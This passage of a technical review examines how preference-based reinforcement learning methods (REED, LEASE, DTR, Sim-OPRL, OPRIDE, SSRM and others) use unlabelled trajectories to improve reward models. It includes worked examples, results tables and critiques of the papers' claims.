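$$L_{\text{contrastive}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\hat y_{t+1}, y_{t+1})/\kappa\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(y_{t+1}, \hat y_k)/\kappa\big)}$$

The distillation loss only trains the prediction to match the real next state, while the contrastive loss also trains it to match that state better than the predictions $\hat y_k$ for other states in the batch do. With $\kappa = 0.005$, increasing a cosine similarity by 0.01 makes its exponential term in the contrastive loss about seven times larger. Under both losses, training adjusts the prediction and treats the real next state as fixed.

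At each feedback session, the algorithm first trains the encoder on prediction, using transitions from the whole buffer, and copies it into the reward model. The rest of the session runs as in PEBBLE. The preference loss also updates the encoder, so training on labels can override what it learned from prediction. In the smallest walker experiment, the 50 queries covered at most 5,000 steps, while the encoder could learn from about 200,000 steps by the last session.

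### How far one label reaches

A simplified reward $\hat r = w^\top z$ shows why the embedding matters. In the SURF section, a label $y$ pushed the difference between two clips by an amount proportional to $y - p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the clips' embeddings and $\eta$ is the learning rate, that push changes the weights, and with them the reward of any unjudged step $u$:

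$$\Delta w = \eta\,(y-p)(z_1 - z_2), \qquad \Delta \hat r(u) = \eta\,(y-p)(z_1 - z_2)^\top z_u$$

Suppose a person prefers a clip of a robot arm holding a cup upright, with embedding (1, 0), to a clip of a spill, with embedding (0, 1). If the model was undecided, so that $p$ is 0.5, and $\eta$ is 1, the weights change by (0.5, −0.5). A third clip shows the arm keeping the cup upright with a grip that has not appeared in any query. If an untrained encoder puts this clip at (0.5, 0.5), the label does not change its reward. An encoder trained to predict next states might put it at (0.9, 0.1), because its outcome resembles the first clip's, and the label would then raise its reward by 0.4.

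The unqueried transitions moved the new grip's embedding, but they didn't determine whether upright cups are good. If the person had preferred the spill, the same embedding would have lowered the grip's reward by 0.4. This fits the cancellation argument, because the transitions only change which rewards the model predicts will be similar. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the work, likewise hypothesises that REED helps the reward model generalise to states and actions outside the labelled data.

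### What REED gained

Metcalf and colleagues tested three locomotion tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. A scripted teacher answered the queries. Each score below is the agent's true reward divided by that of soft actor-critic trained on the true reward, averaged over all of training. An agent can therefore score higher by learning faster, even if its final performance is no better.

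| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Walker, walking | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Quadruped, walking | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 or 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Quadruped, walking | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Cheetah, running | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Cheetah, running | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
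| Pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | Collapsed | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | Collapsed | 0.21 | 0.25 |

For the contrastive version of REED on the quadruped with 50 labels, the main results give a score of 0.31, while the appendix gives 0.83. The higher figure is probably right, since it also appears in the 2022 version of the paper. The appendix probably has an error of its own, because both versions of REED have identical scores on the walker with 1,000 labels for all six kinds of simulated teacher.

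Metcalf and colleagues claim that training with REED on 50 labels performs as well as training without it on 500 in all three locomotion tasks. Their table supports this for the quadruped (0.65 against 0.56) and roughly for the walker (0.66 against 0.74), but not for the cheetah, where REED reached at most 0.70 and PEBBLE, the method without REED, reached 0.86. REED's gain at 50 labels is still large on all three tasks.

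On the robot-arm tasks, the distillation version collapsed, and its encoder gave every state the same embedding. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this can happen because a constant embedding makes the next one trivial to predict. The states recorded in the robot-arm tasks were already very alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9. The contrastive loss penalises a constant embedding because it makes the true next state impossible to tell apart from the others.

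### Was it the unqueried data?

REED also changes the reward network so that it embeds states and actions separately before combining them. Metcalf and colleagues tested this network without the prediction task, and so without training on unqueried transitions.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | New network alone | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 500 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped, walking | 500 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.10 |
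| Pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

They conclude that the new network does not explain the improvement. That is true for locomotion, but on the robot arm the new network did at least as well without the prediction task as with it, so these results are not evidence that the unqueried data helped there.

Another control used camera images and replaced the prediction task with one that matched each image to an altered copy, which teaches the encoder nothing about what happens next. On the walker with 50 labels, this control scored 0.06, the same as PEBBLE, while REED scored 0.18 with distillation and 0.28 with the contrastive loss. With 1,000 labels, image matching reached 0.46, so part of the benefit can come from better image processing. On the cheetah with 250 labels, image matching scored 0.14, compared with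 0.07 for the distillation version of REED.

The paper's best evidence that unqueried transitions improved the reward model comes from an experiment in which new policies were trained from scratch on a frozen learned reward. On the walker and quadruped, these policies did better with REED's reward than with PEBBLE's, so the improvement doesn't depend entirely on how the reward model and the original policy developed together. However, the original policies had also affected which clips received labels.

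### Two losses for unlabelled trajectories

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2023), in *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, also build on PEBBLE, but add two losses. One of them does guess preferences: it assumes that a person would prefer any trajectory that has not been queried. For an unqueried trajectory $\tau$, let $R(\tau)$ be the list of predicted rewards for its states. Let $\tau_g$ and $\tau_b$ be the preferred and rejected trajectories of a labelled pair. The triplet loss is

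$$L_{\text{triplet}}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}\Big[\max\big\{0,\; m + \lVert R(\tau_g) - R(\tau)\rVert^2 - \lVert R(\tau_b) - R(\tau)\rVert\big\}\Big]$$

where $m$ is a margin and the average runs over all labelled pairs. (In the published formula, only the first distance is squared.) The loss pulls the unqueried trajectory's rewards towards those of preferred trajectories and away from those of rejected ones.

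Suppose each trajectory has one step, the preferred reward is 0.8, the rejected reward is 0.2, the unqueried reward is 0.3 and $m$ is 0.5. The loss is 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.65. Raising the unqueried reward to 0.4 lowers the loss to 0.46, even if the robot falls over in the unqueried trajectory.

If queried and unqueried trajectories come from the same source, there is little reason to assume that an unqueried trajectory resembles the winner of a judged pair. It is equally likely to be better than both members of the pair, worse than both, or in between. The assumption becomes more plausible when the policy has improved since the person judged the pair.

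The other loss makes no guess about preferences. It uses action distance, the expected number of actions needed to get from one state to another. If $R_e(s)$ is the output of the reward model's second-to-last layer, the loss is

$$L_{\text{distance}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{state pairs}}\Big[\big(d - \lVert R_e(s_j) - R_e(s_i)\rVert^2\big)^2\Big]$$

The average is over pairs of states from the same trajectory, and $d = j - i$ is the number of steps between them. Verma and colleagues use only the most recent trajectories, because the number of steps depends on the policy. They add the triplet loss, with a weight of 0.5, and the action distance loss, with a weight of 3, to the usual cross-entropy.

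The experiments cover one locomotion task and one robot-arm task, with a scripted teacher. With 1,000 labels, PEBBLE's quadruped reached a return of about 400, while the full method reached about 980, matching soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. With 10,000 labels, the full method succeeded almost every time at sweeping an object into a hole. Each loss alone beat PEBBLE on both tasks, and the two together did better still. The result for action distance alone is the relevant one here because action distance needs no assumption about which trajectories a person would prefer.

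Verma and colleagues also claim to outperform SURF, but they compared their results with SURF's published figures instead of rerunning it. They cite a success rate of about 75% for SURF on the sweeping task. With only two tasks, it is hard to tell how widely the method would work.

### A cliff edge

Both approaches can go wrong when a single action changes the reward a lot. For example, a path might have eleven states, numbered 0 to 10. States 0 to 5 are on top of a cliff and states 6 to 10 are at its foot, so the step from state 5 to state 6 takes the agent over the edge. The person values each state on top of the cliff 2 points more than each state at the foot and otherwise doesn't care where the agent is.

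Action distance treats the fall like any other step. Its loss trains the squared distance between two states' embeddings to equal the number of steps between them. By Pythagoras' theorem, this requires every step in the embedding to be at right angles to all the others. Suppose people have compared only states 0 and 10, and the last layer has learned that they differ by 2 points. By the formula for $\Delta w$, each answer moves the weights along the difference between those two embeddings, which is the sum of the ten steps. The steps are equally long and at right angles, so if the weights started at zero, each step accounts for 0.2 points.

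The reward model now predicts a penalty of 0.2 points for falling off the cliff, instead of 2. It also predicts a penalty of 1 point for walking along the flat top, although the person doesn't care about that. If something else at the foot of the cliff were worth 0.5 points, the policy would jump off to get it.

A direct comparison of states 5 and 6 could correct this, because it would change only the weight on that step. But reward models with the same embedding distances will tend to make the same mistake, so selecting queries by disagreement can miss it, as in SURF. More unqueried walks along the path would only reinforce the distances.

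The original definition of action distance is less vulnerable to this problem. *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues, 2019) defines it as half the expected number of steps needed to go from one state to the other and back. If the fall takes one step and the climb back takes 99, the distance is 50. With the other nine steps still counted as 1, the fall would account for 50/59 of the 2 points, or about 1.7. Verma and colleagues count steps only forwards in time, so a fall from which the agent never returns always has a distance of 1, even though it may be the kind of fall a person most wants to avoid.

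REED allows neighbouring states to have different representations. At the edge of a cliff, stepping forward and stepping back lead to different places, so training encourages the encoder to separate these actions. If people dislike clips of the agent at the foot of the cliff, the reward model can also learn to give a lower reward to the action that leads there.

Tang and colleagues gave this some theoretical support by showing that, under idealised conditions, predicting the next embedding favours features whose next value depends strongly on their current one. These features are the leading eigenvectors of the transition probability matrix. *R2R2* still uses this result in 2026. Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to predictions that take the action into account, as REED's do.

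A feature might be +1 at the top of a cliff and −1 at the foot. One action keeps the agent on the same level 95% of the time, and another switches levels 95% of the time. The feature's expected next value is 0.9 times its current value under the first action and −0.9 times under the second. If the agent chooses between them at random, these multipliers average to zero, so a predictor that ignores actions gains nothing by keeping the feature. A predictor that takes the action as input averages the squares of the multipliers instead, which gives 0.81, so it keeps the feature. These results assume that moves in both directions are equally likely, which is not true of a cliff that the agent can't climb.

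REED is weak at representing events it cannot predict. If a warning light comes on at random and the person wants the robot to stop whenever it does, next-state prediction does not train the encoder to represent the light, so the encoder would have to learn this from the preference labels.

### Pre-training before the first label

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) learns a representation from a fixed dataset without rewards before using any preferences. Its method, FB-PbRL, learns an embedding $B(s)$ for each state, a second embedding that predicts which states the agent will visit later, and a policy that can pursue many different goals. It then uses the preferences to select the goal the policy should pursue.

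The method treats the reward as $B(s)^\top \psi$, where $\psi$ is a vector of at most a few hundred weights. If $B$ is frozen, fitting $\psi$ to preferences is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. In Yang and colleagues' derivation, the vector they fit corresponds to the weights of a linear reward, although they describe the method as avoiding a reward model altogether.

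They tested the method on 16 simulated tasks with 2,000 preference pairs from a scripted teacher. The table compares its average returns in three of the four groups with those of OPRL, the strongest competing preference-based method in each of the three.

| Tasks | OPRL | Frozen representation | Fine-tuned representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
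| Moving a point to a goal | 338 | 69 | 571 |

The frozen representation was useful for locomotion but did badly when the agent had to reach a particular point. Yang and colleagues attribute its limits to pre-training without information about the task. Fine-tuning on the preferences reshaped the embedding to separate good behaviour from bad. With fine-tuning, cutting the preferences from 2,000 pairs to 200 reduced performance on the quadruped by only about 10%.

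These scores don't measure how much the reward estimate improved, because pre-training also improves FB-PbRL's starting policy. The same pre-trained networks with a conventional Bradley-Terry reward model averaged 714 on the quadruped tasks, compared with 847 for the full method and 631 for OPRL. This suggests that much of FB-PbRL's advantage came from pre-training the policy and its value estimates. Isolating the effect on the reward would require training identical new policies on each method's frozen reward, as Metcalf and colleagues did.

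## Fixed datasets where most trajectories are never queried: LEASE and DTR

In offline learning, the setting of the FB-PbRL experiments, the learner gets a fixed dataset of states and actions that another policy recorded, and human labels for a few pairs of segments. A reward model trained on those pairs scores the rest of the dataset, and the policy learns from the scores. An agent that acts during training will eventually do whatever its reward model overrates, and a person who sees the result can object. An offline learner gets no new experience during training, so wrong scores can't be caught this way.

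The datasets are large compared with the number of labels. D4RL, a public benchmark, has datasets of about a million steps for simulated robots such as the walker and the cheetah. A later project, Uni-RLHF, collected 2,000 crowdsourced comparisons for each dataset, each between two 200-step segments. If an algorithm uses 100 of those comparisons, they cover at most 40,000 steps, or about 4% of the dataset.

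### LEASE and its imagined pairs

SURF trained its reward model on unqueried pairs from the replay buffer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, do something similar with a fixed dataset, but they generate the unqueried pairs instead of drawing them from the data. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a transition model on the dataset to predict the next state from the current state and action.
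2. Train three reward models on 100 labelled pairs.
3. While the policy is learning, let it act inside the transition model from time to time, and store the imagined trajectories as unlabelled pairs.
4. Predict a preference for each pair and keep the pairs that pass a selection function.
5. Retrain the reward models on the human labels and the selected pseudo-labels.

In the main experiments, the imagined trajectories train only the reward models. The policy learns from the recorded dataset using CQL or IQL, two standard offline algorithms that avoid relying on actions the dataset doesn't contain.

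The imagined pairs are meant to cover behaviour that the 100 labelled pairs miss. But if the transition model is wrong, the reward model may learn from physically impossible movements. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they did not compare the imagined pairs with pairs drawn from the dataset, which would need no transition model.

The selection function makes two checks. Let $p$ be the average probability that the three reward models give to the pseudo-label, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of their predictions. The function is

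$$f = \mathbf{1}[p > \kappa_p]\cdot \mathbf{1}[s < \kappa_s]$$

and the algorithm keeps a pair only if $f = 1$. For locomotion with CQL, $\kappa_p$ is 0.85 and $\kappa_s$ is 0.05. If the models predict 0.95, 0.93 and 0.90, the average is about 0.93 and the spread about 0.02, so the pair passes. Predictions of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.78 have almost the same average, but their spread is about 0.1 and the pair fails.

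The second check adds little when the first is strict. With three models and an average above 0.95, the standard deviation cannot exceed about 0.07, or 0.09 if the variance is calculated by dividing by two instead of three. The thresholds for the robot-hand tasks with IQL were 0.95 and 0.08, so the second check could reject almost nothing.

### What the bound says

Liu and colleagues also limit, in theory, how much wrong pseudo-labels can distort the training loss. Let $\hat L_u$ be the average loss on the imagined pairs with their pseudo-labels, and $\hat L'_u$ the average loss on the same pairs with their true labels. Their proposition is

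$$\big|\hat L_u - \hat L'_u\big| \le \eta\,\Omega$$

where $\eta$ is an upper limit on the share of pseudo-labels that are wrong, and $\Omega$ is an upper limit on the loss for any single pair. The reasoning is short. A pair with a correct pseudo-label contributes equally to both averages, so only the wrong ones can make them differ, and each of those can contribute a difference of at most $\Omega$.

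Suppose 13% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, and the model is never more than 95% confident. The loss for a confident mistake is then at most $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.0, and the two averages differ by at most 0.39. A model that gives every pair a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, so 0.39 is a large allowance for error.

Liu and colleagues argue that selection keeps both $\eta$ and $\Omega$ under control because the loss on confident pairs is low. The loss against the pseudo-label is low, but $\Omega$ must also cover the loss against the true label. When the pseudo-label is wrong, that loss rises with confidence, from 1.9 at a confidence of 0.85 to 3.0 at 0.95 and 4.6 at 0.99. A stricter threshold removes the less confident mistakes but keeps the most confident one, so it can improve the bound only by reducing $\eta$.

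A theorem then uses the proposition to bound the reward model's expected loss on new pairs. With $N_l$ labelled and $N_u$ imagined pairs, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$L_R \le \hat L_R + \eta\,\Omega + 4\hat{\mathfrak R} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2(N_l+N_u)}}$$

Here $\hat L_R$ is the training loss, and $\hat{\mathfrak R}$ measures the reward model's flexibility, which matters because a flexible model can fit its training pairs without learning anything general. The last term shrinks with more pairs, whether or not a person labelled them. For $\delta = 0.05$, it is 0.41 with 100 labelled pairs and 0.04 after adding 9,900 imagined ones. In the example above, the 0.39 for wrong pseudo-labels would cancel that reduction, although the flexibility term usually shrinks with more pairs too.

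The theorem also assumes that all pairs come from one distribution. The imagined pairs come from a changing policy inside a learned model, and the selection function removes the hard ones, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to LEASE.

### How much LEASE gained

Liu and colleagues tested on six locomotion datasets, with labels from crowd workers, and six robot-hand datasets, with labels computed from the true reward. The table gives averages over three runs, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The results for 2,000 labels come from Uni-RLHF.

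| Tasks | Algorithm | 2,000 labels | 100 labels | 100 labels with LEASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | CQL | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| Locomotion | IQL | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Robot hand | CQL | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| Robot hand | IQL | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

On locomotion with CQL, the 1,900 human answers that LEASE seems to replace added only 1.7 points to the score of the original Uni-RLHF method, which reached 62.8 when Liu and colleagues ran it on the same 100 labels as LEASE. With 20 labels, LEASE still scored 63.6. Liu and colleagues explain that the benchmark's rewards are simple enough to learn from few preferences, which makes it a weak test of a method for saving labels. The walker's medium-expert dataset alone accounts for about 70% of the gain from 59.4 to 64.4, and LEASE's score on that dataset had a standard deviation of 18.1.

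The number of labels seems to matter more on locomotion with IQL, where the gap between 100 and 2,000 labels is 12.7 points, though differences in code may explain part of it. LEASE recovered only 1.2 of those points. On the cheetah's medium-expert dataset, which mixes expert and mediocre behaviour, IQL scored 59.1 with 100 labels, 60.2 with LEASE, and 91.0 with 2,000 labels. Liu and colleagues attribute such results to the narrow range of behaviour in the expert data, which also narrows the range of the imagined pairs.

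They also trained the reward model on all the imagined pairs, without the selection function. Each cell below gives the score with CQL, then with IQL.

| Dataset | 100 labels only | All imagined pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium | 77.4, 71.8 | 76.0, 72.7 | 78.4, 73.0 |
| Hopper, medium | 55.8, 56.7 | 54.4, 53.5 | 56.5, 56.0 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.6, 56.0 | 55.0, 53.9 | 56.4, 55.9 |
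| Cheetah, medium-expert | 48.3, 59.1 | 49.9, 54.5 | 53.2, 60.2 |

Selection improved the score in all eight comparisons. In five of them, using imagined pairs without selection gave a lower score than using none. Many of these differences are only a point or two, but the pattern suggests that unfiltered pseudo-labels can easily make results worse.

Selection had a smaller effect on the pseudo-labels themselves, raising their average accuracy from 85.4% to 87.4% across three robot-hand datasets. The paper's text reports improvements of 2.8% to 6.9%, but its table shows 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. If 87.4% is the accuracy of the accepted pairs, the reward models were clearly overconfident, because the confidence threshold was 0.95.

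### When the policy finds the errors

Even a small average error in the reward model can greatly reduce the learned policy's return. In a further theorem, Liu and colleagues bound how far that return can fall below the return of the policy that collected the data. The reward model's contribution to the bound is its average error on the dataset multiplied by $(1+C)/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $C$ is the average error on the learned policy's own behaviour divided by the average error on the dataset. With a $\gamma$ of 0.99 and an average error of 0.01 on the dataset, this contribution is 2 points of return if $C$ is 1, and 10 points if $C$ is 9. A policy that maximises the learned reward will tend to favour steps that the model overrates, which makes $C$ large.

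In *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) call the reward model's errors "reward bias". They attribute this bias to scarce labels, approximation errors in the network, and the difficulty of working out which steps of a long segment led someone to prefer it.

More labels don't remove that last difficulty. For the robot-hand datasets recorded from people, 2,000 comparisons cover only 25 trajectories, so each trajectory supplies an average of 160 judged segments. Nearly all of the data has been part of some query, but the answers don't show which of a segment's 50 steps mattered.

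Segment length can also distort the scores. Tu and colleagues trained a transformer, a network that reads a whole sequence at once, on 200-step segments and then used it to score a hopping robot's 712-step episode. The predicted reward followed a 200-step cycle for the first 600 steps and hardly reflected the robot's jumps, landings and final fall.

Offline algorithms such as CQL and IQL join parts of different trajectories. If one trajectory reaches a state and another leaves it, the policy can follow the first to that state and the second from there. With accurate rewards, this lets the policy do better than any single trajectory in the data, but an overestimated reward can lead it to join the wrong parts and make a bad decision.

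### A six-state example

In the example of Tu and colleagues, an agent starts in state 1 or 2, passes through state 3 or 4, and ends in state 5 or 6. The dataset holds four trajectories: 1→3→5, 1→4→6, 2→4→5 and 2→4→6. People have made four comparisons:

- 1→3→5 is better than 1→4→6
- 2→4→5 is better than 1→4→6
- 2→4→5 is better than 1→3→5
- 1→3→5 is better than 2→4→6

The step from 4 to 5 has a true reward of 2, but the reward model estimates 3. To complete the example with illustrative numbers, let the true rewards be 1.5 for 1→3, 2 for 3→5, 1 for 1→4, 2 for 2→4 and 0 for 4→6, and suppose the model estimates these correctly.

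| Trajectory | In the dataset | True return | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1→3→5 | Yes | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1→4→6 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 2→4→5 | Yes | 4 | 5 |
| 2→4→6 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| 1→4→5 | No | 3 | 4 |

The estimated returns agree with all four human answers, so the comparisons don't expose the error and may even have caused it. The step 4→5 appears only in the trajectory that won both its comparisons, so training keeps raising its reward. That trajectory's other step, 2→4, also appears in a trajectory that lost, which limits how much its reward rises.

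An algorithm that learns values works backwards from the end. From state 4 it can earn an estimated 3 by going to state 5, or 0 by going to state 6, so it values state 4 at 3. It values state 3 at 2. From state 1, the route through state 3 is worth 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, and the route through state 4 is worth 1 + 3 = 4. The policy goes through state 4 and actually earns 3 in total, half a point less than it would have earned through state 3.

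Caution about unfamiliar actions does not prevent this, because the dataset contains both 1→4 and 4→5. Only their combination is new.

Pseudo-labels would not help either. LEASE might well generate the trajectory 1→4→5 and compare it with 1→3→5. The estimated lead of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.62, so the selection function would reject the pair. If the model had estimated 5 for the step 4→5, the lead would be 2.5 and the probability 0.92. LEASE would then train on the wrong label if the three reward models agreed.

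### DTR

Tu and colleagues' method, DTR, limits this joining by imitating whole trajectories. It builds on the Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from the recent states and actions and a target for the total reward still to come. During training, the target at each step is the total reward that the reward model assigns to the rest of the trajectory.

From state 1, the dataset contains a return of 3.5 through state 3 and a return of 1 through state 4. If the user asks for a high return, the Decision Transformer goes to state 3, because in the data a high return from state 1 followed only that choice. The drawback is that it would also go to state 3 if the step 4→5 were really worth 3 and the joined route were the best one.

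DTR therefore combines imitation with a learned value function $Q$. The policy minimises

$$L_\pi = L_{\text{DT}} - \lambda \sum_i Q(s_i, \hat a_i)$$

where $L_{\text{DT}}$ is the Decision Transformer's error in reproducing the recorded actions and states, and $\hat a_i$ is the policy's own action. The weight $\lambda$ starts at zero and grows steadily, so the policy first learns to imitate trajectories and only later to improve on them. For the walker, the weight (before an adjustment for the size of $Q$) rises to 2, so it is 0.2 after a tenth of training and 1 halfway through.

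DTR also rescales the outputs of its three reward models separately before averaging them. The raw outputs differ little between states, which gives the policy a weak signal. Rescaling after averaging would amplify the models' errors along with the signal.

| Method, with learned rewards | Average score on nine locomotion datasets |
|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 67.5 |
| IQL | 73.3 |
| Imitation and $Q$ with a fixed weight | 78.3 |
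| The same with a growing weight | 80.3 |
| The same with separate rescaling | 79.6 |
| DTR, with both changes | 82.9 |

On six robot-hand datasets, DTR averaged 49.1, compared with 41.3 for the Decision Transformer and 38.1 for IQL. All three methods used 2,000 crowdsourced comparisons.

These gains don't prove that DTR reduces the harm from reward bias, because a better offline algorithm might produce them even with a perfect reward. Tu and colleagues found stronger evidence in tests with the true reward, where the growing weight made little difference and rescaling made performance much worse. Both changes therefore helped only when the reward was learned, as one would expect if they compensate for its errors. The researchers did not measure how often the policy joined segments wrongly.

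DTR's maximum weight also needs tuning. Tu and colleagues say they adjusted it to each environment for the best performance, and it ranged from 0.001 for one door-opening dataset to 3 for one hopper dataset. As with SURF's settings, this tuning is hard to do without the true reward.

### What the unlabelled trajectories added

Tu and colleagues also ran DTR with the same human answers but trained the policy only on the trajectories in the labelled comparisons. This is close to the experiment missing from the early work on reuse. The average score fell from 82.9 to 73.4. About half of the fall came from one hopper dataset, where the score dropped from 92.5 to 49.0. The score on another hopper dataset did not change.

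Their theory puts the benefit in the same place. They bound the policy's shortfall from the best possible one by a sum of two terms. If $N_p$ is the number of labelled trajectories and $N_o$ the number of unlabelled ones, the bound has roughly the form

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{N_p}} + \frac{b}{\sqrt{c_p N_p + c_o N_o}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ change only slowly with the amount of data, and $c_p$ and $c_o$ depend on how long the trajectories are and how well they cover good behaviour. The term $a/\sqrt{N_p}$ is the error from learning the reward, and unlabelled trajectories don't appear in it. They reduce only the other term, the error in estimating values. (The theorem covers a more cautious algorithm than DTR, one that plans for the least favourable reward model consistent with the answers.)

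### Choosing better questions

If a person can still answer questions, the dataset can help choose which ones to ask. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) consider settings such as intensive care, where experimenting on patients is unacceptable but doctors can judge a course of treatment. Their algorithm, Sim-OPRL, learns a transition model from the dataset, as LEASE does, but it asks people about the simulated trajectories, while LEASE guesses the answers.

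To choose a question, Sim-OPRL finds policies that would be optimal under some reward that still seems plausible. It simulates these policies and picks the two resulting trajectories whose comparison is most uncertain. It also penalises states where the transition model is unreliable, to avoid wasting questions on them. In the six-state example, it could simulate 1→4→5 and have a person compare it with 1→3→5, a comparison that cannot be built from the dataset's complete trajectories.

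Pace and colleagues compare Sim-OPRL with OPRL, whose questions are about trajectories from the dataset. OPRL's error bound contains a factor that grows when the dataset covers the best policy poorly. Sim-OPRL's bound doesn't have this factor in the part due to the reward, but both bounds include an error from the transition model. If this error alone causes a shortfall of $\epsilon_T$ and the user will accept a total shortfall of $\epsilon$, the number of questions grows in proportion to $1/(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2$. For an acceptable shortfall of 20 points, raising $\epsilon_T$ from 10 to 15 quadruples the number of questions.

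In a simulation of patients with sepsis, Sim-OPRL needed about 225 preferences to come within 20 points of the best policy, while OPRL needed about 642 even when it chose the most uncertain pairs. An algorithm that could act in the real sepsis environment needed only 75, which suggests how many extra preferences Sim-OPRL needs because its transition model is imperfect. On a cheetah dataset of random behaviour, Sim-OPRL needed 50 preferences and OPRL needed 71.

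Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, keep the questions within the dataset but choose them by their effect on the policy. They train several reward models and a value function $V_i$ for each, then select the two trajectories that maximise

$$\big|\,(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)) - (V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2))\,\big|$$

Suppose one value function gives two trajectories 10 and 6, and another gives them 7 and 9. The functions differ by 3 on the first trajectory and −3 on the second, so the result is |3 − (−3)| = 6, and a comparison of the two trajectories would help decide between the functions. If the second function had given 7 and 3, the result would be 0, because the functions would differ only by a constant, which comparing the trajectories cannot detect.

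OPRIDE also lowers the discount factor where the value functions disagree most. If the discount factor fell from 0.99 to 0.9, a reward overestimated by one point at every step would inflate the value by 10 points instead of 100. Yang and colleagues report strong performance on simulated robot-arm tasks with as few as ten queries.

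## Unlabelled responses in language-model training: SSRM, RLP and DIAL

A language model learns from preferences through much the same loop as a robot. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) treats the text so far as the state and the next token, a word or part of a word, as the action. The reward model scores the complete response once, so the whole response is one trajectory.

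Generating unjudged responses takes only computing time, since no robot has to move. But there are no physical dynamics for a reward model to learn from them, because each new state is the previous text plus the chosen token. REED's next-state prediction would therefore be trivial.

The reward model also starts from a pretrained model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), it starts as the language model plus a randomly initialised linear layer that turns the final embedding into a score. The language model learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes, which resembles an expert's demonstrations more than a robot's unwatched clips. It therefore already contains some information about what people value. Further responses sampled from it contain no new evidence about people, but they might help a reward model make better use of what it learned in pretraining.

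### SSRM

He and colleagues brought SURF's main idea to language models. Their method, semi-supervised reward modelling (SSRM), uses a fixed pool of response pairs, only some of which have labels:

1. Train a preference model on the labelled pairs.
2. Give every unlabelled pair a hard pseudo-label.
3. Keep the pairs on which the model's confidence is at least 0.8.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original language model on the real labels and the accepted pseudo-labels.
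5. Repeat from step 2 with the new model.

The preference model takes the prompt and both responses together as input and predicts "A" or "B", so it compares the responses without scoring either one separately. He and colleagues randomise the order of the responses because a model can otherwise learn to favour a position.

They warn that without the filter, the new model would perform no differently from the first. Suppose the first model is confident about 40 of 100 pairs and gets 36 of them right, and it gets 33 of the other 60 right. A new model that fits all 100 pseudo-labels perfectly gets the same 69 pairs right. If it trains only on the 40 confident pairs, it isn't trained to repeat the first model's answers on the other 60. It may then do better on those 60 if what it learns from the confident pairs also applies to them.

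A threshold of 0.8 is much looser than SURF's 0.99, and even a well-calibrated model would be wrong on one in five of the pairs that barely pass it. He et al. could check the calibration of their models because they had true labels for the whole pool. After training on the labelled quarter of the data, their smaller language model was underconfident, which is safer for this method than overconfidence. After three rounds, its confidence matched its accuracy more closely, especially at high confidence.

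Starting from a fresh copy in each round also limits the damage from wrong pseudo-labels. SURF keeps training the same reward models, so the effect of a wrong pseudo-label stays in their weights. In SSRM, a wrong pseudo-label affects the next model only if that model's training set contains it again. He and colleagues give a different reason for the fresh start, which is that language models tend to overfit when trained repeatedly on the same data.

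### What SSRM gained

He et al. trained two general-purpose language models on subsets of about 700,000 pairs from eight public datasets. They also tested PairRM, a small model that other researchers had already trained to rank responses, and gave it no new labels. The scores below are average accuracies on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

| Model | Parameters | Labelled pairs | Before SSRM | After three rounds | With all labels |
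|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 2 billion | 175,000 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 8 billion | 43,750 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| PairRM | 0.4 billion | None | 58.0% | 70.1% | Not tested |

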